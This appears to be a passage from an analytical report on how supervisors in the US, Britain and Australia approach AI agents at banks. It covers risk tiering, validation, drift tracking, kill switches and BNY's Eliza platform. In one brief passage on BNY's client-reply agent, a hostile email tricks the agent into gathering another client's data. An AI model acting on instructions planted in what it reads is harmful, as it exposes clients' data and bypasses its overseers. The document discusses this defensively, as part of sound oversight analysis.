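- **Consequence:** 1 if the worst plausible failure is a nuisance, 2 if it harms some customers or costs a moderate sum, 3 if it causes a large loss or serious harm.
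- **Transfer of agency:** 1 if the agent only produces text for people to use, 2 if it acts within narrow limits, 3 if it chooses among many actions in several systems.
- **Human oversight:** 1 if a person approves each action, 2 if a person sees the results promptly and can step in, 3 if people check only later.

A total of 3 or 4 puts an agent in the low tier, 5 or 6 in the medium tier, and 7 to 9 in the high tier.

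The first agent sends summaries of internal team meetings to the attendees. A wrong summary is a nuisance, so consequence scores 1. The agent only produces text, so transfer of agency also scores 1. Nobody approves the summaries, but the attendees read them and can correct them, so oversight scores 2. The total of 4 puts the agent in the low tier. The bank could let employees set up such agents themselves, with an inventory entry, a named owner and a block on confidential meetings.

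The second agent reads complaints about card fees and can refund up to $50 per complaint. At 200 complaints a day, it could wrongly pay out $10,000. If someone checks the log once a week, the loss could reach $50,000 over five working days. The bank therefore adds a cap of $2,000 a day, which reduces the worst weekly loss to $10,000. But the cap doesn't protect customers who are wrongly refused. If the agent tends to refuse people who write in poor English, the bank may be treating them unlawfully even if it never overspends. Consequence scores 2. Transfer of agency also scores 2 because the agent moves money within narrow limits, and oversight scores 3 because the log is checked weekly. The total of 7 puts the agent in the high tier.

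In that tier, the bank would want someone independent to test the agent before launch. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the complaints agent, about 300 test cases without a wrong decision would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1%. The bank would repeat the tests when the supplier changed the model. It would also enforce the cap in the payment system, where the agent can't alter it.

The table shows that small changes can move either agent to another tier. It also includes the OCC's own two examples, assuming nobody checks the payments agent until the next day.

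| Agent | Consequence | Transfer of agency | Human oversight | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Low |
| Summariser that also emails clients | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| Refund agent, checked weekly | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | High |
| Refund agent, each refund approved | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Medium |
| Rules-based payments agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | High |
| Advanced model that only drafts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Low |

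A bank that wants a longer scorecard could use the nine factors that Morrison Foerster says the OCC considers potentially relevant: decision consequence, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance (where the system and its data came from), permission scope and interdependencies. But it should let the consequences set a minimum tier that good scores on other factors cannot lower. Simply adding up the scores would defeat the OCC's principle, because the technical factors can almost cancel out the difference in what the systems can do. Suppose the payments agent scores 3 on each of the first four factors and 1 on each of the next three, because it handles little sensitive data and the bank wrote its rules. The drafting model scores 1 on each of the first four and 3 on each of the next three, and both score 2 on each of the last two. On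 a scale from 9 to 27, the payments agent then gets 19 points and the drafting model 17.

Human oversight poses another problem because it both affects an agent's tier and is one of the controls the tier is supposed to determine. The refund agent drops to the medium tier once a person approves each refund. If that person approves 200 refunds a day while barely looking at them, the agent is about as dangerous as before but gets less testing. One solution is to score each agent twice, first as if it had no oversight and then with its actual oversight. The first score would determine how much testing the agent needs, and the second would be used to decide whether it may run.

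Scoring agents one at a time also does not capture the risks they share. Forty-one low-tier agents that run on the same third-party model could all go wrong at once when the supplier updates it. The OCC does not require banks to aggregate AI risk, although it suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations. A bank with a large self-service programme would be wise to count how many of its agents depend on each model.

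### What a non-binding guide can do

The framework describes what examiners may ask about, as Morrison Foerster pointed out to its clients nine days after publication, but not what counts as an adequate answer. A bank with the refund agent can expect questions about spending limits, testing and suspension. But the framework sets no required number of test cases or maximum error rate, so one examiner might accept 300 cases and another might want 3,000.

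This can reasonably be defended, since a single limit on error rates would be too strict for meeting summaries and too lax for letters about money laundering. But some requirements suit almost any agent that can move money. For example, an examiner could ask a bank to switch an agent off and time how long it takes.

Examiners also have limited means of acting on a poor answer. Under the OCC's regulation on guidance, they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice, but they may not issue a "matter requiring attention" (a formal criticism) to a bank for failing to follow it. It is unclear whether they could cite this framework even as an example, since the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it.

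In August 2026, the OCC further limited when its examiners can criticize banks. It will now issue a matter requiring attention only when a bank's conduct meets a listed standard, and it will tailor these criticisms to financial risk, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The OCC and the FDIC said their new standards would focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

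Much of governing agents is process and documentation. If an examiner finds 41 copies of the complaints agent with no clear owners and no record of their permissions, the bank has only a documentation problem until one of the copies does damage. The November framework gives the examiner good reasons to ask about the copies, but under the August standards the examiner may have no formal way to make the bank fix the problem. The OCC may act sooner against a large or complex bank than against a community bank over the same practice, so the framework probably matters more at large banks.

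Large banks may well build their processes around the framework anyway, as they did with the 2011 guidance, although examiners could back that guidance with formal criticism. The framework also gives validators something to cite when they ask a business team to delay an agent, which they had lost under the April guidance. Lawsuits also put pressure on banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, presumably from a very low base, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in coverage.

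### The state supervisors' playbook

The state supervisors' playbook, which Pape reported on in September, came out seven weeks before the OCC's framework. Both are optional for examiners and sort AI uses by risk. The playbook's list of documents is probably its most useful part for a small bank, which may have no AI specialist but can at least use the list to see what papers to have ready. The OCC's framework leaves more to the examiner's judgment and tells examiners to adjust their work at community banks to each bank's size and complexity.

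The playbook could reach far more banks than the framework, but the OCC supervises many of the largest banks. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and the OCC issued its framework without them. A national bank and a state bank could therefore buy the same refund agent and face different questions from their examiners. The vendor would have reason to prepare one set of test results that satisfies the stricter examiner.

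## What supervisors found inside banks in Britain and Australia

The US and Canadian documents set out what banks could or should do about AI, but contain little about what banks actually do. British and Australian supervisors have published some of their findings on this, and their 2025 reviews both found policies that institutions had only partly put into practice. The British review covered machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data to make estimates such as credit scores. The Australian review also covered agents.

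### Britain's principles for model risk

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has its own version of the US guidance. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which banks usually call SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not apply to insurers, credit unions or the British branches of foreign banks.

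SS1/23 has five principles. The first is that a bank should define what counts as a model, list its models and grade them by risk. The second is that its board should decide how much model risk to accept, and a named senior executive should answer for the whole framework. The other three cover development, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs badly. Each bank assesses itself against the principles at least once a year and reports any shortcomings to its board. It sends the assessment to the PRA only if asked. Unlike the US agencies, the PRA expects banks to meet both the principles and the detailed points under each.

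The complaints agent would probably count as a model in Britain. The PRA's definition begins with "a quantitative method, system, or approach", but the output can be "quantitative or qualitative", so a letter to a customer could qualify as output. The rules-based agent that pays invoices probably would not count, because it applies no statistical or financial theory. The PRA still expects banks to have documented controls over such tools. It also asks them to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based tools that affect important decisions.

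Banks are less sure which tools count as models. In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman brought together heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies, who were still debating whether agents do. They also discussed the incentives to classify or declassify a tool. A manager short of validators has a reason not to classify a tool as a model. The banks reported that SS1/23 had significantly increased their headcount. Oliver Wyman advises banks on such problems and may gain from making them sound hard, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

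### What the PRA saw in 2025

In 2025 the PRA reviewed how banks govern AI and machine learning. That October it presented its thinking to 21 firms at two sessions for chief risk officers, according to a PRA notice (2025). The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), describe two main weaknesses in firms' practice.

The PRA found that some banks' model inventories contradicted their own tiering policies. In its example, a bank's policy classifies every AI model as at least medium complexity, but its inventory lists AI models as low complexity. If a bank validates medium-tier models every year and low-tier models every three years, a medium-tier model wrongly listed as low-tier is validated a third as often as the policy requires. The board also gets a wrong picture of the bank's total model risk. The PRA did not say why the entries were wrong. They might have been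 clerical errors, or managers might have been keeping the workload down.

Correct entries can also understate the total risk. The PRA warned that a bank may use the same technique in several countries or portfolios, so that each model looks minor but their combined risk is higher. The 41 copies of the complaints agent would create the same problem.

The other weakness was monitoring. Firms often said that a model's tier determined how often they monitored it, but their policies generally set no numerical limits. A policy might require "more frequent" monitoring of high-tier models without specifying how often, or how much worse a model could get before someone had to act. The PRA told firms that they did not monitor AI models often enough. It suggested that checking every six months may not be often enough for a model that recalibrates itself by adjusting its parameters as new data arrive.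 A fraud model that recalibrates every night would go through about 180 versions between checks.

The PRA can demand documents that no outside researcher would see, so these findings deserve some weight. But it did not publish how many firms it reviewed or how many had each problem. Twenty-one firms attended the sessions, and the PRA may have reviewed a different number. The phrase "instances were observed" could mean three banks or fifteen. The slides also do not mention agents or generative AI, so they are evidence about agents only where an agent has the same weakness as a credit-scoring model.

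On other slides, the PRA gave general warnings about testing, not findings from particular banks. Developers usually test a model on data held back from the same sample they used to train it. Such a test would miss the earlier problem with a credit score trained only on accepted applicants. The PRA also warned that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in messier conditions. This applies to the complaints agent, which may do well on 100 tidy test emails and badly on a forwarded chain containing three people's complaints. The PRA added that a simpler method may be better where AI improves performance only slightly.

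### Explanations that can mislead

Validators often use software to estimate how much each input contributes to a machine-learning model's predictions, commonly with SHAP, LIME or partial dependence plots. They might check, for example, that a credit score depends mainly on repayment history and hardly at all on a customer's postcode.

The PRA warned that these methods are likely to mislead. It based this on research by two of its staff, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, not on the review of firms. The methods assume that a model's inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true. For example, people with high incomes tend to have high credit limits. To isolate the effect of income, a method may test the model on an applicant who earns £150,000 and has a £300 limit. The training data contains almost nobody like that, so the model's prediction is close to a guess, yet it affects how important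 income appears to be. In one ranking on the slides, the variable with the 35th-largest true effect came second.

The error in a particular explanation depends on how closely the inputs are related, so the methods can still be useful despite the research. A validator could check whether several methods agree, or remove an input and see whether the model gets worse. But a bank should not approve a model just because its chart of important inputs looks sensible.

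The methods are less useful for agents, whose inputs are emails, documents and database results. An agent can write an explanation of its decision, but someone has to check that explanation too.

### Eight small updates

Under SS1/23, a bank should retest a model after a material change, and also when a series of changes to a self-adjusting model adds up to a material one. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) explains that the bank should assess the combined changes over a long enough period to decide whether to intervene. The PRA's slides recommend tracking changes that are too small to matter individually. The slides contain no worked example, so the figures below are invented.

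Suppose a card-lending model recalibrates itself monthly. The bank runs each new version on the same 10,000 past applications, so any difference comes from the model, not the applicants. The validated version predicts that 2% of these applicants will default. The bank's policy requires re-validation when this prediction changes by 5%. Each of the next eight updates raises the prediction by 1% of its previous value.

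| Update | Predicted default rate | Change from previous version | Change from validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.08% | 1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 2.10% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 2.17% | 1% | 8.3% |

If the bank compares each version only with the one before, it never re-validates the model, because no update comes near 5%. If it compares each version with the one it validated, the fifth update triggers a review. After eight updates, the increases compound to 8.3%. On £1 billion of lending to these applicants, the model would now predict £21.7 million of defaults, up from £20 million.

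The bank also has to measure changes from the same starting point each time. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.8% a month, and every six months the bank compares the model with the version in use at the previous check. At each check the change is 4.9%, just under the threshold. After a year the prediction has risen by 10% and nobody has re-validated the model.

A total can be correct even when changes within it cancel out. If the average prediction rises by 1% four times and falls by 1% four times, it ends up almost where it started, but students may now get much worse results and pensioners better ones. A bank should also track the results for different groups of customers and count how many individual decisions have changed.

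Cumulative tracking would suit the complaints agent too, although its changes come from edited instructions, new tools and the supplier's new versions. Suppose the bank tests the agent on the same 200 complaints after every change. At validation, 5% of the replies are unacceptable, and each change raises that rate by one percentage point. The bank probably won't notice the effect of any single change, because the result of a 200-case test typically varies by about 1.5 points through chance. After eight changes, the failure rate is 13%, and the bank can expect about 26 bad replies, up from 10 at validation. Comparing the agent with the validated version reveals a decline that the bank would miss if it compared each version only with the one before.

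This works only for changes that affect the test replies. The bank would need a separate record of permissions, with its own rule for when a new permission requires review.

### Triggers, fallbacks and kill switches

The PRA suggested that banks set clear numerical triggers for re-validation and link them to the amount of model risk the board has accepted. In the card-lending example, 5% is arbitrary until it is tied to an amount of money. If the board can accept an error of £1 million in £20 million of expected defaults, 5% is the right threshold. A validator who wants to stop a model can then point to a limit the board set.

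The PRA also warned that an AI model may get worse so abruptly that a bank has little time to fix it. It suggested that banks consider approving a fallback model in advance or running a challenger model, a second model that handles the same cases for comparison. In extreme cases a bank could use a kill switch to turn the system off. A recession can make even a well-tested credit score much less accurate, so the slides are too simple when they attribute such declines to poor testing during development.

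A lender can fall back on last year's scorecard, which is less accurate but already validated. If a bank turns off its complaints agent, employees have to write the replies. At 15 minutes per reply, 200 complaints a day require 50 hours of work, or about seven full-time employees. If the bank has moved those employees to other jobs, complaints will pile up. The bank could also fall back on an older version of the language model, but only while the supplier still offers it.

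A kill switch also has to stop every copy of an agent. If the bank disables the original complaints agent, the other 40 copies keep running unless the platform can stop them together. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised the possibility that agents will need kill switches, along with circuit breakers that would halt AI activity when problems emerge, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*.

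### What firms told the Bank of England

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables to ask regulated firms what was slowing their adoption of AI. One was for smaller and UK-focused banks, one for the largest international banks, and one for insurers. The Bank's summary reports what participants said without naming anyone.

Participants said that their second-line risk teams were cautious about AI, which could delay its deployment, but disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. The teams were cautious partly because of a shortage of people who understand the technology, and partly because they wanted to be able to prove that they had met every supervisory expectation. Similarly, the flexible principles in the 2011 US guidance came to work much like rules.

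Several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. It relies on understanding how a model's inputs lead to its outputs. A validator can see from a credit scorecard, for example, that a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 40 points, but can't trace a large language model's output through billions of parameters in the same way. These participants wanted more emphasis on testing whole systems, monitoring them and limiting what they can do.

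They have an interest in saying this, because validation costs them money and delays their products. But the PRA's research supports part of the argument. If standard methods can misrepresent a machine-learning model with 50 or so inputs, a validator is unlikely to be able to fully explain a language model. It is less clear whether firms are ready to rely more on monitoring, as they want to, because the PRA found monitoring policies without numerical limits.

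The participants also doubted that keeping a human in the loop would work for agents. The Bank's summary gives no reason, but the number of actions is a likely one. If the complaints agent queries a database or changes a record eight times per complaint, and a person spends 20 seconds approving each action, 200 complaints a day would require almost nine hours of approvals. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo would take far less time.

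Despite these complaints, firms at all three roundtables supported the PRA's regulatory framework. Several called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their support is compatible with their criticism of validation because SS1/23 leaves banks considerable freedom in how they validate models. The PRA still expects them to review a model's conceptual soundness, but nobody has settled what that means for a language model supplied by a vendor.

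The firms' praise is weak evidence that SS1/23 works, because they were talking to their own supervisor and have good reason to prefer broad principles to detailed rules. One of the three roundtables was for insurers, to whom SS1/23 does not apply. The firms' criticisms of their own risk teams are more informative, since firms gain less by admitting to a supervisor that they lack expertise.

Some participants asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice. The PRA's slides partly met this request. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, published *AI in financial services*, a collection of examples from its supervisory work and testing programmes.

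### How many British firms use agents

The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on October 26, contains their latest survey. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

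Most of these agents have limited freedom. In the survey, firms could report using more than one kind of agent.

| Type of agent | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supports people's decisions | 80% |
| Acts within predefined rules | 46% |
| Needs human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starts and completes actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned uses. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within the next year.

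Controls were less common than policies. Almost all firms (94%) had business-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which checks whether a system reveals confidential information. If 80% of firms have agents and about 50% report ongoing monitoring, at least 30% (more than 30 of the 105 firms) have agents but don't report ongoing monitoring. Many of these agents may only draft text for employees, but the complaints agent also began by doing that.

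The survey gives the percentages that the PRA's slides lack, but it was voluntary, as *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026) noted when the survey opened. Firms with a well-run AI programme may have been more willing to answer. The answers were also self-reported, and a head office can report only the agents and settings it knows about. The 2% figure is therefore better evidence of what firms have approved than of what their employees have built.

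The survey also shows that the PRA's evidence may become outdated quickly. In the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of AI uses. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. The categories and respondents differ, so these figures don't measure the increase exactly, but the PRA's slides on self-adjusting models now describe a smaller part of what banks run.

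Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. A third of firms said poor visibility into external systems limited their use of them. A bank can't track the cumulative changes in a supplier's model if the supplier doesn't announce them.

British authorities have since paid more attention to agents. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. This judgment is about the technology in general, and the Bank did not report finding such failures inside British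 banks.

### What Australia's supervisor found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation funds, which manage Australians' retirement savings. In late 2025 it examined AI at selected large institutions, and in April 2026 it described their common weaknesses in a letter to the whole industry (APRA, 2026).

APRA was concerned that employees were using AI tools outside approved controls. It approved of letting employees experiment, but found that many institutions relied on policies or after-the-fact checks and had few technical restrictions to prevent misuse. For example, a policy may forbid employees from putting customer data into an outside chatbot, but security staff may only discover a breach days later. A technical restriction would block the upload. Prevention matters more with an agent, which could send a thousand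 letters before anyone notices a problem. A platform that prevents employees from removing the complaints agent's approval step would be safer than a policy forbidding it.

The problems described in APRA's letter and at the British roundtables may be linked. If the risk team takes six months to approve a tool, employees have more reason to use an unapproved one. APRA did not report such a link, but that possibility is a reason to give employees quick access to low-risk tools as well as block dangerous ones.

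APRA also found that institutions had not adapted their identity and access management to AI agents. These systems control who may open which files, and banks designed them for employees, who join, change jobs and leave. If the complaints agent uses its author's login, the database log records the agent's customer lookups as the author's. If the agent has its own account, the account may keep working after the author leaves, because the personnel department only reports the departure of employees. APRA asked for strong control over privileged accounts and over what agents do.

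### Checks that came too late

The institutions relied on point-in-time and sample-based assurance, which APRA considers poorly suited to AI that gives variable outputs and changes over time. Few had continuous validation or monitoring.

The criticism of point-in-time checks is sound where a supplier can replace the model at any time. The criticism of sampling needs qualifying, because sampling is the normal way to estimate the error rate of something that behaves differently each time, provided the sample is large and recent enough. Suppose the complaints agent sends 4,000 replies a month and 1% are seriously wrong. An auditor who reads 25 at random has a 78% chance of seeing no serious error (0.99^25). By the earlier rule of thumb, they would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A bank could have software check every reply for obvious faults and have people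 read a few hundred each month.

Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the competence for effective challenge because they did not have the skills and tools to assess AI, especially when it involved agents, automated decisions or AI-written code. Their checks often came after the institution had deployed the system. APRA found that many boards, too, were still learning enough to question managers about AI, and that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations.

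APRA also saw little evidence that contracts with suppliers had specific terms on audit rights, changes to models or notice of incidents. Some institutions depended heavily on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had a robust contingency plan or had tested how they would switch suppliers. A fallback like the one the PRA suggested is of little use if it runs on the same supplier's model. Participants in the British roundtables expected switching to get harder as firms build agents into their main business processes.

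APRA's letter is the better evidence about agents, because its findings on access and audit skills are specifically about them. Its findings on drift and bias apply to AI generally, and its concern about unapproved tools covers simple chatbots as well as agents. Like the PRA, APRA did not publish how many institutions it examined or what share had each weakness. It chose large institutions and wrote to the industry about common weaknesses, so the letter is not a balanced survey. Smaller institutions may have fewer specialists but also fewer agents. The British and Australian reviews reached similar conclusions about infrequent checks, which makes it less likely that either supervisor had picked unusual firms.

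APRA has been firmer than the US agencies about what it expects and how it will enforce it. It expects institutions to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, assign owners from design to retirement, and keep people involved in high-risk decisions. It also expects continuous monitoring, in proportion to how critical each use is. APRA said it would take stronger supervisory action against institutions that fail to manage AI risks adequately, and pursue enforcement where appropriate. It considers its existing standards broad enough to cover AI, so it has not written new rules, although it may still change the standards.

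APRA then included AI governance in its corporate plan in August (Cueto, 2026, *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*). It will also model disruption from AI for the first time in its 2027 stress test, which estimates how institutions would cope with a crisis (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*). Eighty of the top 100 service providers are outside Australia.

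## BNY: employees building agents inside a bank

APRA wanted institutions to prevent the misuse of AI with technical restrictions as well as policies. BNY (Bank of New York Mellon), a US bank, says it has built such restrictions into Eliza, an internal platform on which any employee may build an agent. BNY mainly holds and moves assets for other financial firms. It had $59.3 trillion of clients' assets in its care at the end of 2025, so a serious mistake there could spread well beyond the bank.

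The most detailed accounts of Eliza come from BNY and two of the bank's technology suppliers, OpenAI and Microsoft. Each supplier published a customer story about BNY (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, *The making of a frontier firm*). These promotional stories are useful for learning how BNY has arranged its approvals, but much less useful for judging how well the approvals work.

### Who builds, and with what

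Fortune's *How BNY's new AI tool Eliza is minting an army* (2024) reports that in 2024 employees could build agents after passing a two-hour session on handling data safely and double-checking answers. By December 2025, every employee had to complete training before using Eliza, and 99% of the workforce had done some. BNY also runs a 40-hour course in which each participant builds a working prototype. About 2,300 people had finished it when Microsoft published its story in May 2026, so the great majority of builders have had only shorter training.

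Estimates of how many BNY employees build agents vary. OpenAI reported 20,000 employees "actively building agents", BNY's *Annual Report 2025* put the share at nearly 50% of employees, and Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* says more than one in three has built one. BNY has nearly 50,000 employees, so the estimates range from about 17,000 to 25,000 people. They may differ because only some definitions of a builder include someone who built one agent at a hackathon and never opened it again. None of these sources gives the number of agents.

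Builders can choose among language models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to BNY's *Technology & Innovation* page, Eliza gives employees access to approved datasets. Microsoft says the platform also draws on Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and the bank's customer-relationship software. At least one agent, which reports on employees' training, has "permission-aware access", which presumably means that users see only the records they are authorized to see.

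These accounts leave out whether an agent built by an employee can send emails or change records, or can only read data. That is probably the most important fact about the platform, since read-only agents need much less review.

### From an idea to a release

Microsoft's story includes an employee on the foreign exchange desk whose team spends hours pulling revenue figures out of PDF charts. Suppose this employee builds an agent that reads the charts, calculates the monthly change and drafts an explanation. This hypothetical agent would go through BNY's actual steps.

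The employee writes the instructions and chooses a model inside Eliza. The platform automatically applies tags, access controls and approval steps, and collects telemetry, a running record of what the agent does. At first only the employee can use the agent. BNY's *AI in the Next Phase* (2025) mentions risk, data-usage and security reviews for the tools the bank calls solutions, but not for personal agents, so it seems nobody reviews each personal agent separately. Reviewing each one would be hard. At one working day per review, 20,000 agents would keep about 90 reviewers busy for a year.

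Eliza originally allowed only private agents, but by December 2025 certain teams and roles could share theirs with up to ten colleagues. Sharing changes the risk even if the agent stays the same, because a colleague doesn't know what the builder has learned about its errors, such as that it misreads charts with two vertical axes. If the agent runs with the builder's access, colleagues may see revenue data they are not entitled to. If it runs with each user's own access, it can reach different data for each of them, and the builder has tested it with only one set of permissions.

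If the whole department comes to rely on the agent, BNY would presumably treat it as a solution. OpenAI describes three groups that may then become involved:

- A data use review board considers the proposed use, with members from cybersecurity, privacy, intellectual property and supplier management.
- An AI release board looks at the project again before it goes into production.
- The Enterprise AI Council, a senior group, evaluates uses that are new in kind or could have a large impact.

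Microsoft describes sixteen steps between an idea and a working agent, including compliance checks and model risk evaluations. The April 2026 guidance does not cover agents, so the bank seems to put some of them through model risk review voluntarily. Neither supplier explains which agents get this review or what reviewers test.

| Stage | Who uses it | Approval | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | The builder | Automatic limits in Eliza; no individual review described | No count of agents; nearly 50% of employees build them |
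| Shared agent | Up to ten colleagues | Only certain teams and roles may share | No count |
| Solution | A business line | Risk, data-usage and security reviews | More than 400 |
| Digital employee | Works in the bank's systems under a human supervisor | Details not given; has its own credentials | Nearly 140 |

OpenAI reported more than 125 tools in production at BNY in December 2025, and the annual report gave 160. BNY's website now lists more than 400 "AI-enabled solutions", a figure that also appears in PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). The website's total includes predictive analytics and anomaly detection, so some of the increase may come from counting older kinds of AI.

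### Giving an agent its own login

BNY's "digital employees" are bundles of agents with their own identity. In Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), chief executive Robin Vince explains that the bank gives them a login and an email address so that they can operate much "as a human would inside the environment". Each one also has an employee number and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

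A separate identity avoids the problems the complaints agent had when it used its author's login, and anyone with questions about a digital employee has a named supervisor to ask. BNY is also developing a formal process for bringing in digital employees, scoring their work and eventually retiring them, which should leave fewer forgotten accounts.

The bank's first digital employee for payments has a narrow job. It reads the address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out whether, for example, "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. According to Microsoft, a check that used to take five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds, and open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Neither figure is an error rate, so a validator would also want to know how many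 corrected payments still had the wrong country and how many of those the reviewer caught.

Another digital employee answers clients' questions about payments. It reads a client's email, judges how urgent it is, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply. A human manager reviews the draft before it goes out, as PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) also reports. The review is a sensible control on the reply, but it happens after the agent has searched the records. If a hostile email tricks the agent into collecting another client's data, the manager has to notice that data in the draft.

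The quality of the human review therefore matters, and one episode in Microsoft's story raises questions about it. Reviewers were sending back some of the payments agent's work. The team concluded that the work was not wrong and that the reviewers were used to the old way of doing things, so it responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining". The team may well have been right, but Microsoft does not explain how the team checked. A bank that teaches reviewers to reject less often could lose some of the independent judgment it was relying on. It would be safer to have someone outside the team judge a sample of the rejected cases without knowing who had rejected them.

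### Approving the platform once

In effect, BNY approves the platform and its limits once, lets low-risk agents run inside those limits, and sends only the more consequential ones to full review. The Pentagon has used a similar approach for its own agent builder, and the OCC's tiering also reserves the strictest controls for agents that could do the most harm. If a full review took ten working days, reviewing all 160 solutions BNY had at the end of 2025 would require about seven reviewers for a year, whereas reviewing all 20,000 agents would require about 900.

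The approach works only if employees can't get around the limits. Watt Wanapha, BNY's deputy general counsel, told OpenAI that Eliza "standardizes permissions, security, and oversight across all models and tools". But roughly half the workforce also has a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and in late 2025 a small group was trying ChatGPT Enterprise. If Eliza blocks an employee from doing something, they might try it in one of those other tools, so the bank needs comparable limits on every tool.

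The platform also keeps changing. BNY is adding Google's Gemini Enterprise to Eliza so that employees can build agents that analyse financial reports and historical trends, according to CIO Dive. At a training session Microsoft observed, a facilitator changed a setting and an upload option appeared. Such a change can be harmless, but it could give thousands of agents a new source of data, including documents from outsiders. A new version of a language model could also affect thousands of agents. If it caused one agent in 200 to fail, about 100 of 20,000 would fail, and the builder of a private agent may be the only person able to notice. "Once" therefore has to mean once per material change to the platform. Wanapha acknowledges part of this, saying that the bank has to keep evaluating projects as models shift.

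Another condition is that agents end up in the right tier, although most builders are not risk specialists. BNY reports that the majority of builders now come from outside its engineering teams. A platform can do much of the sorting by checking what an agent can do. An agent that can write to a payment system or email a client should go to review, whatever its builder thinks of it. Agents that only produce text are harder to sort. If a colleague releases collateral based on an agent's summary of a loan agreement, a mistake could cost millions. The platform records the summary but not the decision, so the bank has to ask people how they use the output.

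The bank could check its tiering by having specialists examine a random sample of low-tier agents. By the rule of thumb used earlier, if they examined 300 agents and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be 1%, or 200 wrongly tiered agents out of 20,000. Sampling heavily from agents that handle client data or run hundreds of times a day would be more efficient.

Finally, the bank has to notice when an agent outgrows its tier. The foreign exchange agent might start as one person's shortcut and a year later supply a figure for the board's papers, without any change to its instructions. Eliza's telemetry could show some of this growth, such as more users, more runs or a new data source. Limiting sharing to ten colleagues helps, but people could get around the limit by copying the agent. If ten colleagues each make a copy and share it with ten others, 111 people are using versions of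 the same agent and nobody has broken the limit. OpenAI reports that teams often build on other teams' agents, so the bank would benefit from counting related agents together. BNY has the data to set triggers for reassessing an agent's tier, but neither it nor its suppliers describe any.

Even if all this works, the full reviews could become the bottleneck. BNY is exploring a tool that would let any employee record a piece of work and get draft instructions for a new digital employee in about an hour instead of weeks. The sixteen-step review may be manageable for 140 digital employees, but if a few thousand employees each propose one, the bank will need many more reviewers, a shorter process or a good way to turn proposals down.

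### What outsiders cannot check

The accounts from BNY, OpenAI and Microsoft don't give review times, the number of rejected agents or any incidents. Wanapha says good governance has let the bank "move much more quickly", which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without review times. The number of rejections matters even more, because a description of the process can't show whether the release board is providing effective challenge. A board that turns down one project in five probably is, while one that approves everything may be a formality. With thousands of agents, a bank of this size has probably had some minor failures, and an account of how it found one would be better evidence than another success story.

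These accounts also include no independent assessment of Eliza's controls. Supervisors may have tested them, but they normally keep such findings confidential. Investors have limited information too. On the July 2026 earnings call, Vince said the bank was getting a return on its AI investment but did not "break out the very specific economic numbers", according to Benzinga's *Bank of New York Mellon Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

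### Other banks' choices

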